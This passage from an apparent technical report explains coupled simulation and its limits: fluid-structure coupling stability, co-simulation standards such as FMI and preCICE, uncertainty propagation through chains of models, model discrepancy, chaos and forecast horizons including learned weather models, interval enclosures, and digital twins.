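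The roles can also be swapped, so that the fluid program receives the force and sends back the motion. In the toy problem, the error factor becomes −m_s/m_a, or −1/2, so the error shrinks and the values run 0, 1.5, 0.75, 1.125. But the factor is enormous for very fine ripples, which have almost no added mass, and a finer grid allows finer ripples. Causin and colleagues found that with 20, 40 and 60 grid intervals along the vessel, ω had to be below 0.046, 0.022 and 0.014. They concluded that the swapped method seems to have no practical use.

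A better approach is to give the structure program an estimate of how the fluid will react. Suppose we guess that the added mass is 1.5 and move that part to the left side:

(m_s + 1.5) × new a = f − (m_a − 1.5) × old a

The error factor changes from −2 to −0.2, and the successive values are 0, 1.2, 0.96. *Robin conditions* work similarly, by exchanging a combination of force and motion. Nobile and Vergara report that these conditions greatly reduce the added-mass effect. *Quasi-Newton* methods instead estimate the reaction from the results of earlier iterations.

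### A standard plug and a coupling library

The Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI) is a free standard for packaging a simulation model so that other programs can run it. As of August 2026, the latest release was 3.0.2, which the FMI Project's *FMI 2.0.5 and FMI 3.0.2 released* (2024) describes as a maintenance release with no new features. The Modelica Association (2026), which maintains the standard, lists 286 tools that support it and is preparing version 3.0.3.

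The FMI Project's *Functional Mock-up Interface Specification* defines an FMI unit as a ZIP file containing a description file and code for a fixed set of functions. The description lists every exposed variable, how the variables depend on one another and which optional features the unit supports. In the co-simulation version, the unit includes its own solver. The functions set the unit's inputs, advance it by a given time and read its outputs, while the equations inside can stay hidden.

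The standard does not cover the *orchestrator*, the program that runs the units and passes data between them. *Co-simulation of Continuous Systems* (2018) treats the order of the units and the step length as inputs to the orchestrating algorithm. As the example of the two blocks shows, either input can change the result, so two tools can run the same units correctly and get different answers. *An Empirical Survey on Co-simulation* (2019) describes how orchestrators can also adjust the step length during the run.

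*Algebraic loops* are another source of differences. They occur when a variable depends on itself at the same instant through other variables. For example, acceleration may determine the fluid force while the force determines the acceleration. *Co-simulation* (2017) warns that ignoring such a loop can cause a prohibitively large error. It adds that detecting a loop among black-box units requires extra information about which outputs depend on which inputs.

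To solve a loop during a co-simulation step, the orchestrator has to save each unit's state, run the step, restore the saved state and try again with better inputs. This is called *rollback*, which is optional in FMI. A unit without it can't take part in ordinary iterated coupling, although *COSTARICA estimator for rollback-less systems handling in iterative co-simulation algorithms* (2022) proposes an estimator for such units.

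Sudden events also need special handling. The FMI specification includes an example of a unit that simulates a bouncing ball and reports its height every 0.1 seconds. The unit calculates the bounces internally, but its reports miss the moments of impact, so a second program that depends on the impacts would not receive them. FMI 3.0 lets a unit stop early when an event happens, and an optional event mode gives the values just before and after. Both the unit and the program running it have to support these features.

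The open-source library preCICE also supplies the coupling algorithm. More than 100 research groups use it, according to *preCICE v2* (2021). Each simulation program needs a small adapter, and the library handles communication, the schedule and the test for when to stop iterating. The programs can run in turn or at the same time, and compute each step once or repeatedly, according to *Evaluation of preCICE (version 3.3.0) in an Earth System Model Regridding Benchmark* (2025). The library also transfers values between grids that don't match, for example by copying from the nearest point. This works for temperature, but copying point forces from 10 grid points to 20 would double the total force, so forces need a method that preserves their sum.

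Up to version 2, the coupling library preCICE held exchanged values constant when the two programs used different time steps. *A waveform iteration implementation for black-box multi-rate higher-order coupling* (2025) describes the replacement, completed in version 3.2. The programs now exchange values from several moments within each time window, and the library fits a smooth curve through them. In iterated coupling, both programs return to the start of the window and repeat it with the new curve. *A time adaptive multirate Quasi-Newton waveform iteration for coupled problems* (2025) extends quasi-Newton acceleration to this method, even when the programs adapt their time steps during the run.

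### The Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 because of an error at an interface between two programs. The spacecraft fired small thrusters during its flight to Mars, and software on the ground calculated the impulse from each firing and wrote it to a file for the navigation team. The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the software used pound-force seconds, so the navigators underestimated each impulse by a factor of 4.45. They had aimed to pass 226 kilometres above Mars. NASA's investigation board later estimated the actual height at about 57 kilometres, below the 80 kilometres considered survivable.

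The file contained ordinary numbers in the expected places, so a check of the format alone would have passed it. FMI allows a better check, because a unit's description can express each variable in basic units such as kilograms, metres and seconds, with a conversion factor. Pound-force seconds and newton-seconds have the same basic units but different factors, so a tool can convert the value or report an error. However, the specification allows tools to ignore the unit definitions, and if only one side defines its units, the number passes through unchanged.

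Two variables can have the same units but different meanings. Torque and energy have the same basic units, and the FMI specification calls its own check unsatisfactory for such cases. Similarly, one program may measure pressure in pascals relative to a vacuum, and another relative to normal air pressure. If nobody notices, the structure program applies an extra load of about ten tonnes per square metre.

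A standard can specify the file format, the functions, the order in which a program may call them and how units report time. Testers can check all of this one unit at a time, but not stability, which depends on what the unit is connected to. If a supplier replaces a wall of mass 4 with one of mass 1, in a fluid with an added mass of 2, the error factor changes from −1/2 to −2, even though both wall models can comply fully with FMI.

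## How uncertainty passes through a chain of models

Even a perfect interface between two models passes on the first model's errors. Suppose each model in a chain doubles the relative error it receives and adds one percentage point of its own. The error is 1% after the first model, 3% after the second, 7% after the third and 1,023% after the tenth.

If the last model feeds back into the first, errors go around the loop repeatedly, and the *loop gain* is the factor by which each trip multiplies them. It works like g, the factor by which each time step multiplies existing errors in a simulation with a learned component. With a loop gain of 0.9, an error of 1 added on every trip builds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A loop of three models that each double errors would have a loop gain of 8, so the error would grow on every trip.

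### Worst-case bounds

A model has *Lipschitz constant* L if changing its input by some amount never changes its output by more than L times that amount. If model number i also adds an error of at most δᵢ, then

error after three models ≤ L₃L₂δ₁ + L₃δ₂ + δ₃

If every L is 2 and every δ is 1%, this gives 4% + 2% + 1% = 7%. For a loop with Lipschitz constant ρ, the bound is δ/(1 − ρ), which exists only if ρ is below 1.

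Carlberg, Guzzetti and colleagues (2019), in *The network uncertainty quantification method for propagating uncertainties in component-based systems*, derive an error bound for fast models that stand in for accurate ones. The modeller starts from the answer the fast loop settled on, runs the accurate models around the loop once, and measures how far the answer moves. The accurate loop would settle within that distance divided by 1 − ρ of the fast loop's answer. If a temperature moves by 1 kelvin and ρ is 0.9, the error is at most 10 kelvin. The modeller still needs a value of ρ that holds for the accurate models.

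These bounds grow fast because they multiply the worst response of every model, even when no single error can cause them all. Suppose one model doubles errors in temperature and halves errors in pressure, and the next does the reverse. Each has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the bound for the pair is 4, but together they leave every error unchanged. After five such pairs, the bound is 1,024 and the true factor is still 1. The bounds also don't account for sign. If the loop gain is −0.9, each trip around the loop partly cancels the last and the error settles at 0.53, but the bound is still 10.

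### Sampling the chain

The usual alternative is to give each uncertain input a probability distribution. The modeller draws a value for every input, runs the whole chain, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the output is.

In *Uncertainty Quantification in Multiscale Models of Charge Transport in Organic Semiconductors*, Chen, van der Hoorn and Baumeier (2025) traced uncertainty through a chain of models for a material used in light-emitting diodes. Molecular dynamics packed 1,000 molecules into a box, density functional theory supplied their electronic properties, and a third model calculated how long a charge takes to hop across the box. The uncertainty came from one setting in the density functional theory calculation, which they varied over six values. They used the resulting scatter to assign distributions to 9,765 quantities and drew 50,000 samples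 from them. The middle 99% of crossing times ran from about 5 to 250 nanoseconds.

To find the source of this spread, one group of quantities was varied at a time. Varying the energies of a charge on each molecule changed the crossing time by a factor of about 30. Varying the strengths of the coupling between molecules changed it by only a factor of 2, although there were nearly nine times as many of them.

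The random error of a sampled average shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of runs, however many inputs there are. Reducing it to 1% of the output's standard deviation takes 10,000 runs. If each run of the chain takes a day, 10,000 runs take about 27 years on one machine. Rare events need even more runs, and estimating a one-in-a-million failure probability to within 10% takes about 100 million. *REMAL* (2026) points out that when the models form a loop, every sample also needs its own iteration.

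Replacing the slow models with surrogates can save time. A common choice is a *Gaussian process*, which fits a smooth curve through the known runs and gives a standard deviation that grows with distance from them. *Linked* Gaussian processes pass both the prediction and its uncertainty to the next model. A bell curve passed through a curved function does not stay a bell curve, so the method replaces the result with the closest bell curve, according to *Fast and Accurate Emulation of Complex Dynamic Simulators* (2025).

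Abboud, de Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Coupled Multiphysics Systems via Gaussian Process Surrogates*, tested surrogates on a loop of two simple formulas whose correct answer is 0.357. With 20 training runs for each formula, the 95% range for the answer was 0.331 to 0.379. With 200 runs for each, the range was about a thousand times narrower.

Another way is to combine models of different accuracy. Suppose we have 100 runs of a fine model and 10,000 runs of a coarse one, which include the same 100 cases. We can then use

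estimate = fine average over 100 + a × (coarse average over 10,000 − coarse average over 100)

The bracket measures how far the 100 cases differ by chance from the larger sample, and a is a scaling factor. If the two models' outputs have a correlation of 0.95, the best choice of a makes this estimate as precise as one from about 940 fine runs. A constant bias in the coarse model does not affect the estimate, because it cancels in the bracket. *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (2026) cites uses such as finding the conditions in which an aircraft starts to flutter.

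### Reusing samples from each model

Sometimes nobody can run the whole chain, because different teams own the parts. *A decomposition-based approach to uncertainty analysis of feed-forward multicomponent systems* (Amaral, Allaire and Willcox, 2014) presents a method in which each team samples its own model separately and the results are combined afterwards. *A Domain Decomposition Approach for Uncertainty Analysis* (Liao and Willcox, 2015) applies a similar method, using importance sampling, to a physical region split into pieces.

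Suppose a team doesn't yet know what temperatures its model will receive, so it runs 500 cases below 400 kelvin and 500 above. The upstream model later turns out to give temperatures above 400 kelvin 80% of the time. The team can reuse its existing runs by giving each hot case a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each cold case a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Because the weights are uneven, the 1,000 runs give only about as much precision as 735 equally weighted runs. Reweighting can't correct for an upstream temperature far outside the range the team sampled.

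Carlberg and colleagues extend component-wise methods to loops. Each component calculates the uncertainty in its outputs and passes it to its neighbours, and this repeats until the results settle. The components pass a formula in terms of the original random inputs, not just a distribution, which preserves the information that two outputs depend on the same input. Carlberg and colleagues note that some earlier methods for two coupled components did not allow for shared inputs.

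### Errors with a shared cause

Shared inputs matter because the size of a combined error depends on whether its parts move together. For two errors with standard deviations a and b and correlation r,

combined standard deviation = √(a² + b² + 2rab)

Two errors of size 1 add up to 1.41 if they are independent and to 2 if they are perfectly correlated. With 100 such errors, the total is 10 if they are independent and 100 if they are perfectly correlated. Even a weak correlation has a large effect when there are many errors, since a correlation of 0.1 between every pair raises the total from 10 to 33.

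Models in a chain often share sources of error. Two models may use the same force field or the same measurements, or leave out the same process. In the charge-transport study, all 9,765 quantities depend on one setting, but the sampling drew each of them independently. Chen and colleagues justify this by noting that the energies of nearby molecules are practically uncorrelated in this material. That only partly justifies it, because changing the setting changes all the quantities at once. The six direct calculations, which kept the quantities together, gave crossing times between 6.4 and 95 nanoseconds. The range from the independent sampling includes these times, but it describes a different kind of uncertainty.

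Treating errors as independent can also make the uncertainty too large, because it ignores how errors can offset each other. When uranium-235 splits, it almost always produces two main fragments, so if the assumed yield of one fragment is too high, the assumed yields of others must be too low. *Generation of fission yield covariance matrices and its application in uncertainty analysis* (2026) found that treating the yields as uncorrelated gives an uncertainty of about 4% in the heat the fission products release.

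When a surrogate runs in a loop, its errors share a cause, because it produces nearly the same error whenever its input is nearly the same. With a loop gain of 0.9, a constant error of 1 builds up to 10. If the modeller instead draws an independent random error with standard deviation 1 on every trip, the standard deviation of the accumulated error settles at only 2.3. Abboud and colleagues avoid this underestimate by drawing errors that are correlated for similar inputs.

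### Model discrepancy

So far, the uncertainty has come from inputs and surrogates. But a model can be wrong even with the best possible parameters, and this remaining error is its *model discrepancy*. Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed in 2001 to include it as a separate term:

measurement = model(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

Here x is the input, θ is the parameters, and δ is the discrepancy, represented with a Gaussian process. Smyl notes that leaving out δ often biases the fitted parameters. For example, a fitted thermal conductivity may be wrong because it compensates for a heat path missing from the model.

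The difficulty is distinguishing δ from an error in θ. For example, a spring that softens as it stretches might have a true force of 10x − x² at extension x, while the model assumes a linear force, θx. Fitting the model to many measurements between x = 0 and x = 2 gives θ = 8.5, although the stiffness for small movements is 10. If we include a discrepancy, θ = 10 with δ = −x² matches the data perfectly, but so does θ = 8.5 with δ = 1.5x − x². Every value of θ has a discrepancy that makes it fit perfectly, so no number of measurements of this kind can determine θ.

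The answer then depends on what the modeller assumed about δ. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) warns that this assumption can keep influencing the parameter estimates however much data the modeller collects. It also says that researchers still widely consider the method a gold standard for predictions *between* tested conditions, where only the sum of the model and δ matters.

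*Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) describes Matthew Plumlee's remedy, which constrains δ so that it cannot reproduce the effect of changing θ. For the spring, the average of xδ(x) over the tested range must be zero, which gives θ = 8.5. This value is unique, but it is the best-fitting stiffness for that range, not a property of the spring. Testing only up to x = 1 would give 9.25.

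Some engineers get a similar result by fitting the parameters first and then modelling the remaining error. *Process Optimization Under Uncertainty for Improving the Bond Quality of Polymer Filaments* (2026) does this for 3D printing. This approach is fine for predicting forces in the tested range. But if a second model uses the fitted value of 8.5 to calculate small vibrations, the frequency will be 8% too low. Measuring a second quantity, such as that frequency, would help to separate the two errors.

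A discrepancy engineers measured for one model may also stop being valid when another model supplies the inputs, because those inputs may fall outside the tested range. If the upstream model gives the spring an extension of 4, the linear model predicts a force of 34, but the true force is 24. δ was fitted without data there, so the usual Gaussian process estimate of it falls back towards zero.

The upstream model's errors may also have affected how the downstream model was fitted. Suppose the upstream model always gives extensions 10% too large, and engineers use those extensions to fit a spring's stiffness. The stiffness comes out about 9% too low, but the calculated forces are right because the two errors cancel. If someone later corrects the upstream model, the forces become about 9% too low. Testing the spring model alone would not show which upstream model it must be used with. Similarly,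 improving one part of a tuned climate model can expose an error elsewhere.

### Bent fuel assemblies in a reactor

The fuel in a pressurised water reactor sits in assemblies about 4 metres tall and about 2 millimetres apart. Water flow, heat and radiation slowly bend them, and in the 1990s this stopped some control rods from going all the way in. Abboud and colleagues simulated a row of 15 assemblies over an 18-month cycle. One program calculates the water's forces on the bent assemblies. Another calculates how those forces bend them further, and the new shapes feed back into the first program.

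Replacing both programs with Gaussian process surrogates made the calculation nearly 100 times faster. The surrogates added an uncertainty of at most 0.26 millimetres, compared with displacements of about 10 millimetres. This uncertainty doesn't include errors the surrogates inherited from the programs they were trained on.

Abboud and colleagues used *Sobol' indices* to find out which inputs mattered. An input's first-order index is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if we knew that input exactly. Combinations of inputs have indices too, and *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) notes that the number of indices grows too quickly to estimate them all by plain sampling. Nine inputs have 511 indices. The researchers sorted their inputs into nine groups and ran the loop 11,000 times. The first-order indices added up to nearly 1, so combinations of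 groups accounted for little of the variance.

The main source of uncertainty changed during the cycle. Before irradiation, the initial shape of the assemblies explained most of the variance. By the end of the cycle, the main sources for new assemblies were hydraulic: the inflow and outflow conditions and one poorly known parameter of the flow model. For assemblies in their third cycle, the initial shape was again the main source for several kinds of bending, especially S-shaped bending. Better measurements of old assemblies would therefore reduce uncertainty more than a better model of creep, the slow deformation of metal under load, which was at most a secondary source.

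These shares depend on the distributions that Abboud and colleagues assigned to the inputs, all of which they assumed to be independent.

### From emissions to French rivers

Evin, Hingray and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty sources in a large ensemble of hydrological projections*, studied a longer chain with no loop. An emission scenario drives a global climate model, which drives a finer regional one. A statistical step then corrects the regional model's known biases, and a hydrological model calculates river flow from the corrected weather. The ensemble used 3 scenarios, 6 global models, 9 regional models and 4 hydrological models, and contained 144 projections for 1,735 places on French rivers.

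They fitted a smooth trend to each projection to separate lasting change from natural ups and downs. They then split the projected change for 2071 to 2099 into

change = average + scenario effect + global model effect + regional model effect + hydrological model effect + remainder

The spread of each effect shows how much that link contributes to the uncertainty. The fit also works when some combinations are missing, which was necessary because only 17 of the 54 possible pairs of global and regional models were available.

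| River flow | Main sources of spread | Unexplained remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest month of the year | emission scenario, then regional climate model | 10–20% in the south, 20–40% in the north |
| Annual average | regional and global climate models; scenario in the southeast | mostly 20–40% |
| Highest day of the year | global and regional climate models, about equally | from 20–40% to over 60% at some sites |

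Hydrological models contributed a lot to the uncertainty in low flows but little to the uncertainty in high flows. Often one or two models caused most of the spread at a given link in the chain. For example, one regional model warms unusually strongly in summer and another unusually weakly, and the same difference reappears in evaporation and then in low river flows.

The large remainders suggest that a model's effect often depends on which other models it is joined to, although errors in the fitted trends also contribute. There is direct evidence of this dependence in some regional models, which treat airborne particles differently from the global model that drives them. This changes the simulated summer sunlight, and the project discarded several pairs for this reason. An error budget made by testing each link alone would miss a substantial part of the spread here, unlike in the reactor,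 where the effects of the inputs nearly added up.

The bias correction makes the climate models' output resemble the weather record that the project used to test the hydrological models. This keeps the hydrological models' inputs close to the conditions they were tested on, at least for the past climate. For a warmer climate, the correction relies on the assumption that the biases stay the same.

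Evin and colleagues caution against reading the 144 projections as probabilities. They used only one bias-correction method, so the measured spread does not reflect uncertainty in that step. The spread also does not reveal errors that all the models share. Of the four hydrological models, only ORCHIDEE includes the effect of rising carbon dioxide on plants, which reduces evaporation and leaves more water in the rivers. ORCHIDEE is also the main reason the hydrological models disagree about average flows around Paris. Without it, the measured uncertainty there would have been smaller, even though the other three models all omit the effect of carbon dioxide on plants.

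## Chaos and how far ahead a simulation can predict

Errors can grow inside a single model as well as along a chain of models. In a chaotic system they grow even if the equations are perfect, because two nearly identical starting states soon lead to very different outcomes. The *prediction horizon* is the time after which a forecast's error exceeds a stated tolerance.

### Why better data buys so little time

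While an error is small, it grows on average as

error(t) ≈ error(0) × e^(λt)

The number λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*, the long-run average growth rate of a very small error:

λ = the limit of (1/t) ln(error(t)/error(0)), as error(0) goes to zero and then t goes to infinity

To find the horizon, set the error equal to the tolerance and solve for t:

horizon = (1/λ) ln(tolerance / initial error)

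If errors double every 1.5 days, λ is ln 2/1.5, or 0.46 per day. With an initial error of 0.1 kelvin and a tolerance of 3 kelvin, the horizon is 7.4 days. Reducing the initial error tenfold extends the horizon to 12.3 days, and reducing it tenfold again extends it to 17.3 days. Each tenfold reduction adds about five days, however small the error already is.

How fast errors grow also depends on the weather. In 1965, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz studied a 28-variable model of the atmosphere and found that errors as large as those in real observations took from a few days to a few weeks to become intolerable. Forecasters therefore run an *ensemble*, typically 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states (Palmer 2024, *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*). If the forecasts spread apart quickly, the weather is hard to predict that day.

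### Lorenz's finite limit

By the formula, we can forecast as far ahead as we like if the data are good enough. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, argued that this may not be true of the atmosphere, because errors grow faster in small motions than in large ones.

In three-dimensional turbulence, an eddy of size L has a typical speed proportional to L^(1/3), so it turns over in a time proportional to L^(2/3). An error needs about that long to spread from eddies half that size to eddies of size L. If the last step, to the largest scale, takes time T, the step before it takes 2^(−2/3) T, or 0.63T. Adding all the steps gives

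T (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …) = T / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 T

For T = 5 days, the forecast lasts this long:

| Size of the eddies where the error starts | Days until it reaches the largest scale |
|---|---|
| 1/2 of the largest | 5.0 |
| 1/4 | 8.1 |
| 1/8 | 10.1 |
| 1/16 | 11.4 |
| 1/1,024 | 13.4 |
| infinitely small | 13.5 |

Once the data resolve eddies as small as a thousandth of the largest size, making the data perfect extends the forecast by only about three hours. With the constants Lorenz chose, cloud-sized motions are predictable for about an hour, ordinary weather systems for a few days and the largest patterns for a few weeks.

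The result depends on how energy is divided among the scales. If small eddies are weak enough, every step takes the same time, so the sum is infinite. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019) simulated the borderline case in *Atmospheric predictability*. Lorenz had expected no limit in that case, but they found one and could not explain the disagreement.

They also address a theorem that seems to contradict Lorenz. For a two-dimensional viscous fluid, mathematicians have proved that the error at any later time is at most a fixed multiple of the initial error, so a small enough initial error allows a forecast of any length. But as a simulation includes finer eddies, the multiple in the theorem grows exponentially, while confining the initial error to finer eddies shrinks it much more slowly. This continues until the grid is fine enough for viscosity to smooth the flow, and atmospheric models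 are at least seven or eight orders of magnitude too coarse for that. Leung and colleagues conclude that the limit is finite in practice. (The multiple is only an upper bound, so its growth doesn't by itself prove that errors grow that fast.)

Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the equations for three-dimensional fluids have a strict limit on how far ahead they can predict. In Physics Today's *Butterfly effects*, Roger Pielke and colleagues object that a real butterfly couldn't cause a tornado, because friction between air molecules would damp out such a tiny disturbance. This matters little to forecasters, who already miss motions far larger than a butterfly's.

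### Estimates for the real atmosphere

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. The report extrapolated from an early global model in which errors doubled every five days.

Modern estimates mostly come from *twin experiments*, in which researchers run one model twice from slightly different starting states and time how long the runs take to become as different as two randomly chosen days. In models detailed enough to simulate storms directly, this takes about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. In 2019, Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful mid-latitude forecasts to about 15 days. Averaging an ensemble of forecasts removes some of the unpredictable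 detail, and in a 2015 study such averages had skill up to about 23 days ahead.

A twin experiment treats the model as perfect, so it measures how fast errors grow in the model. If the model damps small motions too strongly, the experiment overestimates how far ahead the system can be predicted.

Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined ensembles whose initial errors were greatest at the longest wavelengths. They suggest that these large-scale errors, and not just errors that spread up from the smallest eddies, often limit today's forecasts of regional weather. If so, better measurements of large-scale patterns would help, even though nobody can observe every eddy.

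### Learned weather models

A learned weather model is a neural network trained on decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere one fixed time step ahead, often 6 to 24 hours. It repeats the step to forecast further ahead.

Hurricane forecasts show how useful these models have become. Google DeepMind (2026), describing a paper published in *Nature* in August, reports that its WeatherNext model's three-day cyclone forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, roughly a decade's worth of progress. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Lowry (2026) reports that DeepMind's model was the most accurate for storm tracks so far that season, ahead of the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts in the Atlantic and the Pacific. In *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, Meszaros (2026) reports that when Hurricane Isaias formed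 in October, conventional models first predicted it would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start.

An extra day of accuracy at three days is very valuable, but it is consistent with the two-week limit. It shows only that earlier forecasts were still far from that limit.

### Tiny errors that fail to grow

Learned models predict the weather well, but they get the growth of very small errors wrong. Palmer describes a 2023 test by Tobias Selz and George Craig, who shrank the usual uncertainty in the starting state by a factor of 1,000. The small-scale errors then grew very fast in a physics-based model, but not in Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei.

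*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models that generate their own ensembles, using 50 forecasts from one date in June 2021. In all four, errors moved towards larger scales over time, as they should. But at wavelengths of about 400 kilometres, the hybrid model NeuralGCM started with less than a tenth of the spread of a conventional ensemble and never reached it. The other three started with about the full spread at that scale, so their errors had no room to grow and the test can't show whether they would have grown fast enough.

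In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the slow growth of tiny errors to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. Pangu-Weather consists of four separate networks with different time steps. The 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and tiny errors in it grew slowly. Errors in the 1-hour network grew much faster, at a rate closer to that of a physics-based model, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

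Some of that loss may have a simpler cause, which is that the 1-hour network takes 24 times as many steps and each step adds its own error. A toy system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones gives more direct evidence, because Hassanzadeh and colleagues could measure its Lyapunov exponents. A network trained on all the variables at short time steps reproduced the true exponent fairly well. One trained on only the slow variables at longer steps had an exponent about an eighth of the true value, and its forecasts were much more accurate.

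Their explanation is that the coarse networks learn the average effect of small motions, as a closure does, without the rapid error growth that those motions cause. They also trained a network to run the weather backwards, and it was skilful up to 6.5 days into the past. Running physical equations backwards normally fails almost at once, because friction in reverse amplifies every small error.

This makes a learned model a poor tool for measuring how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted. If the model lacks the fast error growth behind Lorenz's argument, it will seem to allow longer forecasts even if the atmosphere does not.

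### A month of weather from one starting state

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, to look for better starting states. They ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, calculated how to change each starting value to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. For 732 starting times in 2020, the mean squared error at ten days fell by 86% on average. In 61 cases fitted to 32 days of weather, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days. They concluded that some starting states allow large-scale weather to be predicted more than 30 days ahead, and that small-scale errors may affect it only weakly.

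The method needs to know the weather it is reproducing, so it can't yet produce a real forecast. At four days, the improved starting states reduced the error by 62% in GraphCast but only 21% in another model, Pangu-Weather. This is partly because Pangu-Weather can't use all of the adjusted values, but much of the correction probably compensated for errors in GraphCast itself.

A follow-up by Vonich and Hakim (2026), *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, casts more doubt on the result. They left the starting state unchanged and adjusted the network for each forecast. Adjusting about 90,000 numbers in the network again reduced the ten-day error by 86%, and adjusting only 1,536 still reduced it by 71%. A better fit therefore doesn't show whether the starting state or the model was wrong, just as measurements of the softening spring could not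 separate its stiffness from the model discrepancy.

They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The table shows how much the adjusted starting states alone reduced the error over ten days.

| Changes accepted | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| any that help GraphCast | 79% | 14% |
| only those that help both | 31% | 21% |

The second row is a better estimate of how much of the error came from the starting state, although the two models could share a fault. Vonich and Hakim now say that possible overfitting makes their earlier reading of the 30-day result uncertain. The experiments show that an optimiser can make GraphCast follow a month of known weather, which is a much weaker result than showing that the atmosphere is predictable for a month.

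### Trajectories, statistics and bounds

Chaos limits forecasts of a *trajectory*, the exact sequence of states, but statistics and bounds may remain predictable. One example is a rule that repeatedly doubles a number x between 0 and 1 and drops any whole-number part. Errors double at every step, so a starting value correct to 16 digits can't predict x beyond about 53 steps. But for almost every starting value, x is below 0.3 in 30% of steps in the long run, and it always stays between 0 and 1.

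A simulation can still get the statistics wrong. An ordinary computer stores about 53 binary digits of x, and each doubling discards one, so the simulated x soon reaches exactly zero and stays there.

Weather forecasters use the same distinction. The European forecasting centre ECMWF reports that its 2013 ensemble predicted the Madden–Julian oscillation, a pattern of tropical storms that moves slowly around the globe, up to about 27 days ahead. It could predict El Niño-related monthly average sea temperatures months ahead, because the ocean changes slowly.

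Past statistics remain a good guide only if the conditions that produced them continue. Changed forcing, such as more carbon dioxide, can shift them, and a tipping point can shift them suddenly. A simple example is

x′ = r + x − x³

where r is an outside influence that slowly increases. As r rises from 0 to 0.38, the system settles at values of x that rise from −1 to −0.63. At r = 0.39 that resting state no longer exists, and x jumps to 1.16. Nobody could infer the size of the jump from the average of the earlier values, and a 3% error in r is enough to get its timing wrong. Learned climate models face a similar problem, since models that agreed about the past diverged when researchers warmed the sea.

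A bound on x can hold even when x jumps. At x = 2 the rate of change is r − 6, and at x = −2 it is r + 6. If x starts between −2 and 2, it therefore stays there as long as r stays between −6 and 6, whatever path x takes. This is relevant to the objection that chaos rules out verified AI, because a safety specification may require only a bound of this kind.

### Enclosures that a computer can guarantee

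*Interval arithmetic* replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain it, and rounds the endpoints outwards after every operation. For example, the sum of [1, 2] and [3, 4] is [4, 6]. If we apply this to every step of a simulation, and include a bound on the error of the time-stepping method, the result is an *enclosure*, a set that provably contains the true solution.

Enclosures tend to become too wide. If x lies in [1, 2], a simple program computes x − x as [−1, 1] instead of 0, because it treats the two x's as independent. Enclosing the states in an upright box can also add width. If a system turns a square of states by 45 degrees at each step, the square stays the same size, but an upright box around the turned square is 1.41 times as wide, and the next step has to start from that box. After 20 steps the enclosure is 1,024 times too wide.

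Boxes that turn with the flow avoid much of this, as does cutting a large set into small pieces, but neither method removes the stretching that chaos causes. In Lorenz's three-variable system of 1963, λ is about 0.91, so predicting one more unit of time ahead requires about 0.4 more decimal digits of accuracy in the starting values. A computer can supply 40 extra digits for a mathematical problem, but instruments such as thermometers can't measure a physical system's starting values that precisely.

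Warwick Tucker found a way around long forecasts when he studied that same system:

x′ = 10(y − x)

y′ = 28x − y − xz

z′ = xy − (8/3)z

Simulations of these equations trace a chaotic, two-winged shape called the Lorenz attractor. For decades, mathematicians couldn't rule out that the chaos was temporary and that the true solutions eventually settle into a repeating cycle. In 1999, Tucker proved that the chaos persists in the true solutions.

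The solutions repeatedly cross a plane. He divided part of that plane into small rectangles and used interval arithmetic to enclose where each rectangle lands at its next crossing. All of them landed inside the starting region, and nearby solutions moved apart as chaos requires. Each later lap from one crossing to the next also starts in that region, so the calculation for one lap covers them all. Solutions that pass close to the resting point at the origin can take arbitrarily long to leave, so he analyzed the motion near that point separately, using mathematical analysis.

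The proof also shows that long-run averages exist and are the same for almost every nearby starting state. The attractor persists under small changes to the equations, so the conclusion doesn't depend on having the coefficients exactly right.

Tucker's method depends on the system having few dimensions. A plane has two, so cutting each side into 1,000 parts gives a million rectangles. GraphCast's starting state has 10.8 million adjustable numbers, and just halving the range of each would give 2^(10.8 million) boxes.

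## Digital twins and how well they have worked

Weather forecasters cope with chaos by correcting their model with new observations several times a day and forecasting again. Engineers and doctors now try to do something similar for individual machines and patients, using models they call digital twins.

The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) gives the definition that reviewers of medical twins have since used as their yardstick. A *digital twin* is a model of one particular system that receives updates from that system's data, predicts what the system will do and informs decisions about it. An ordinary simulation of a steel beam describes any beam of that shape, but a twin describes the beam in one particular bridge, rust included. For that beam, the loop could run like this:

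1. *Measure.* With a load of 6.7 tonnes, the model predicts a sag of 12.0 millimetres, give or take 0.4. A sensor accurate to 0.3 millimetres reads 13.2.
2. *Update.* The program weighs the two values by their uncertainties:

   new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), where K = 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.64

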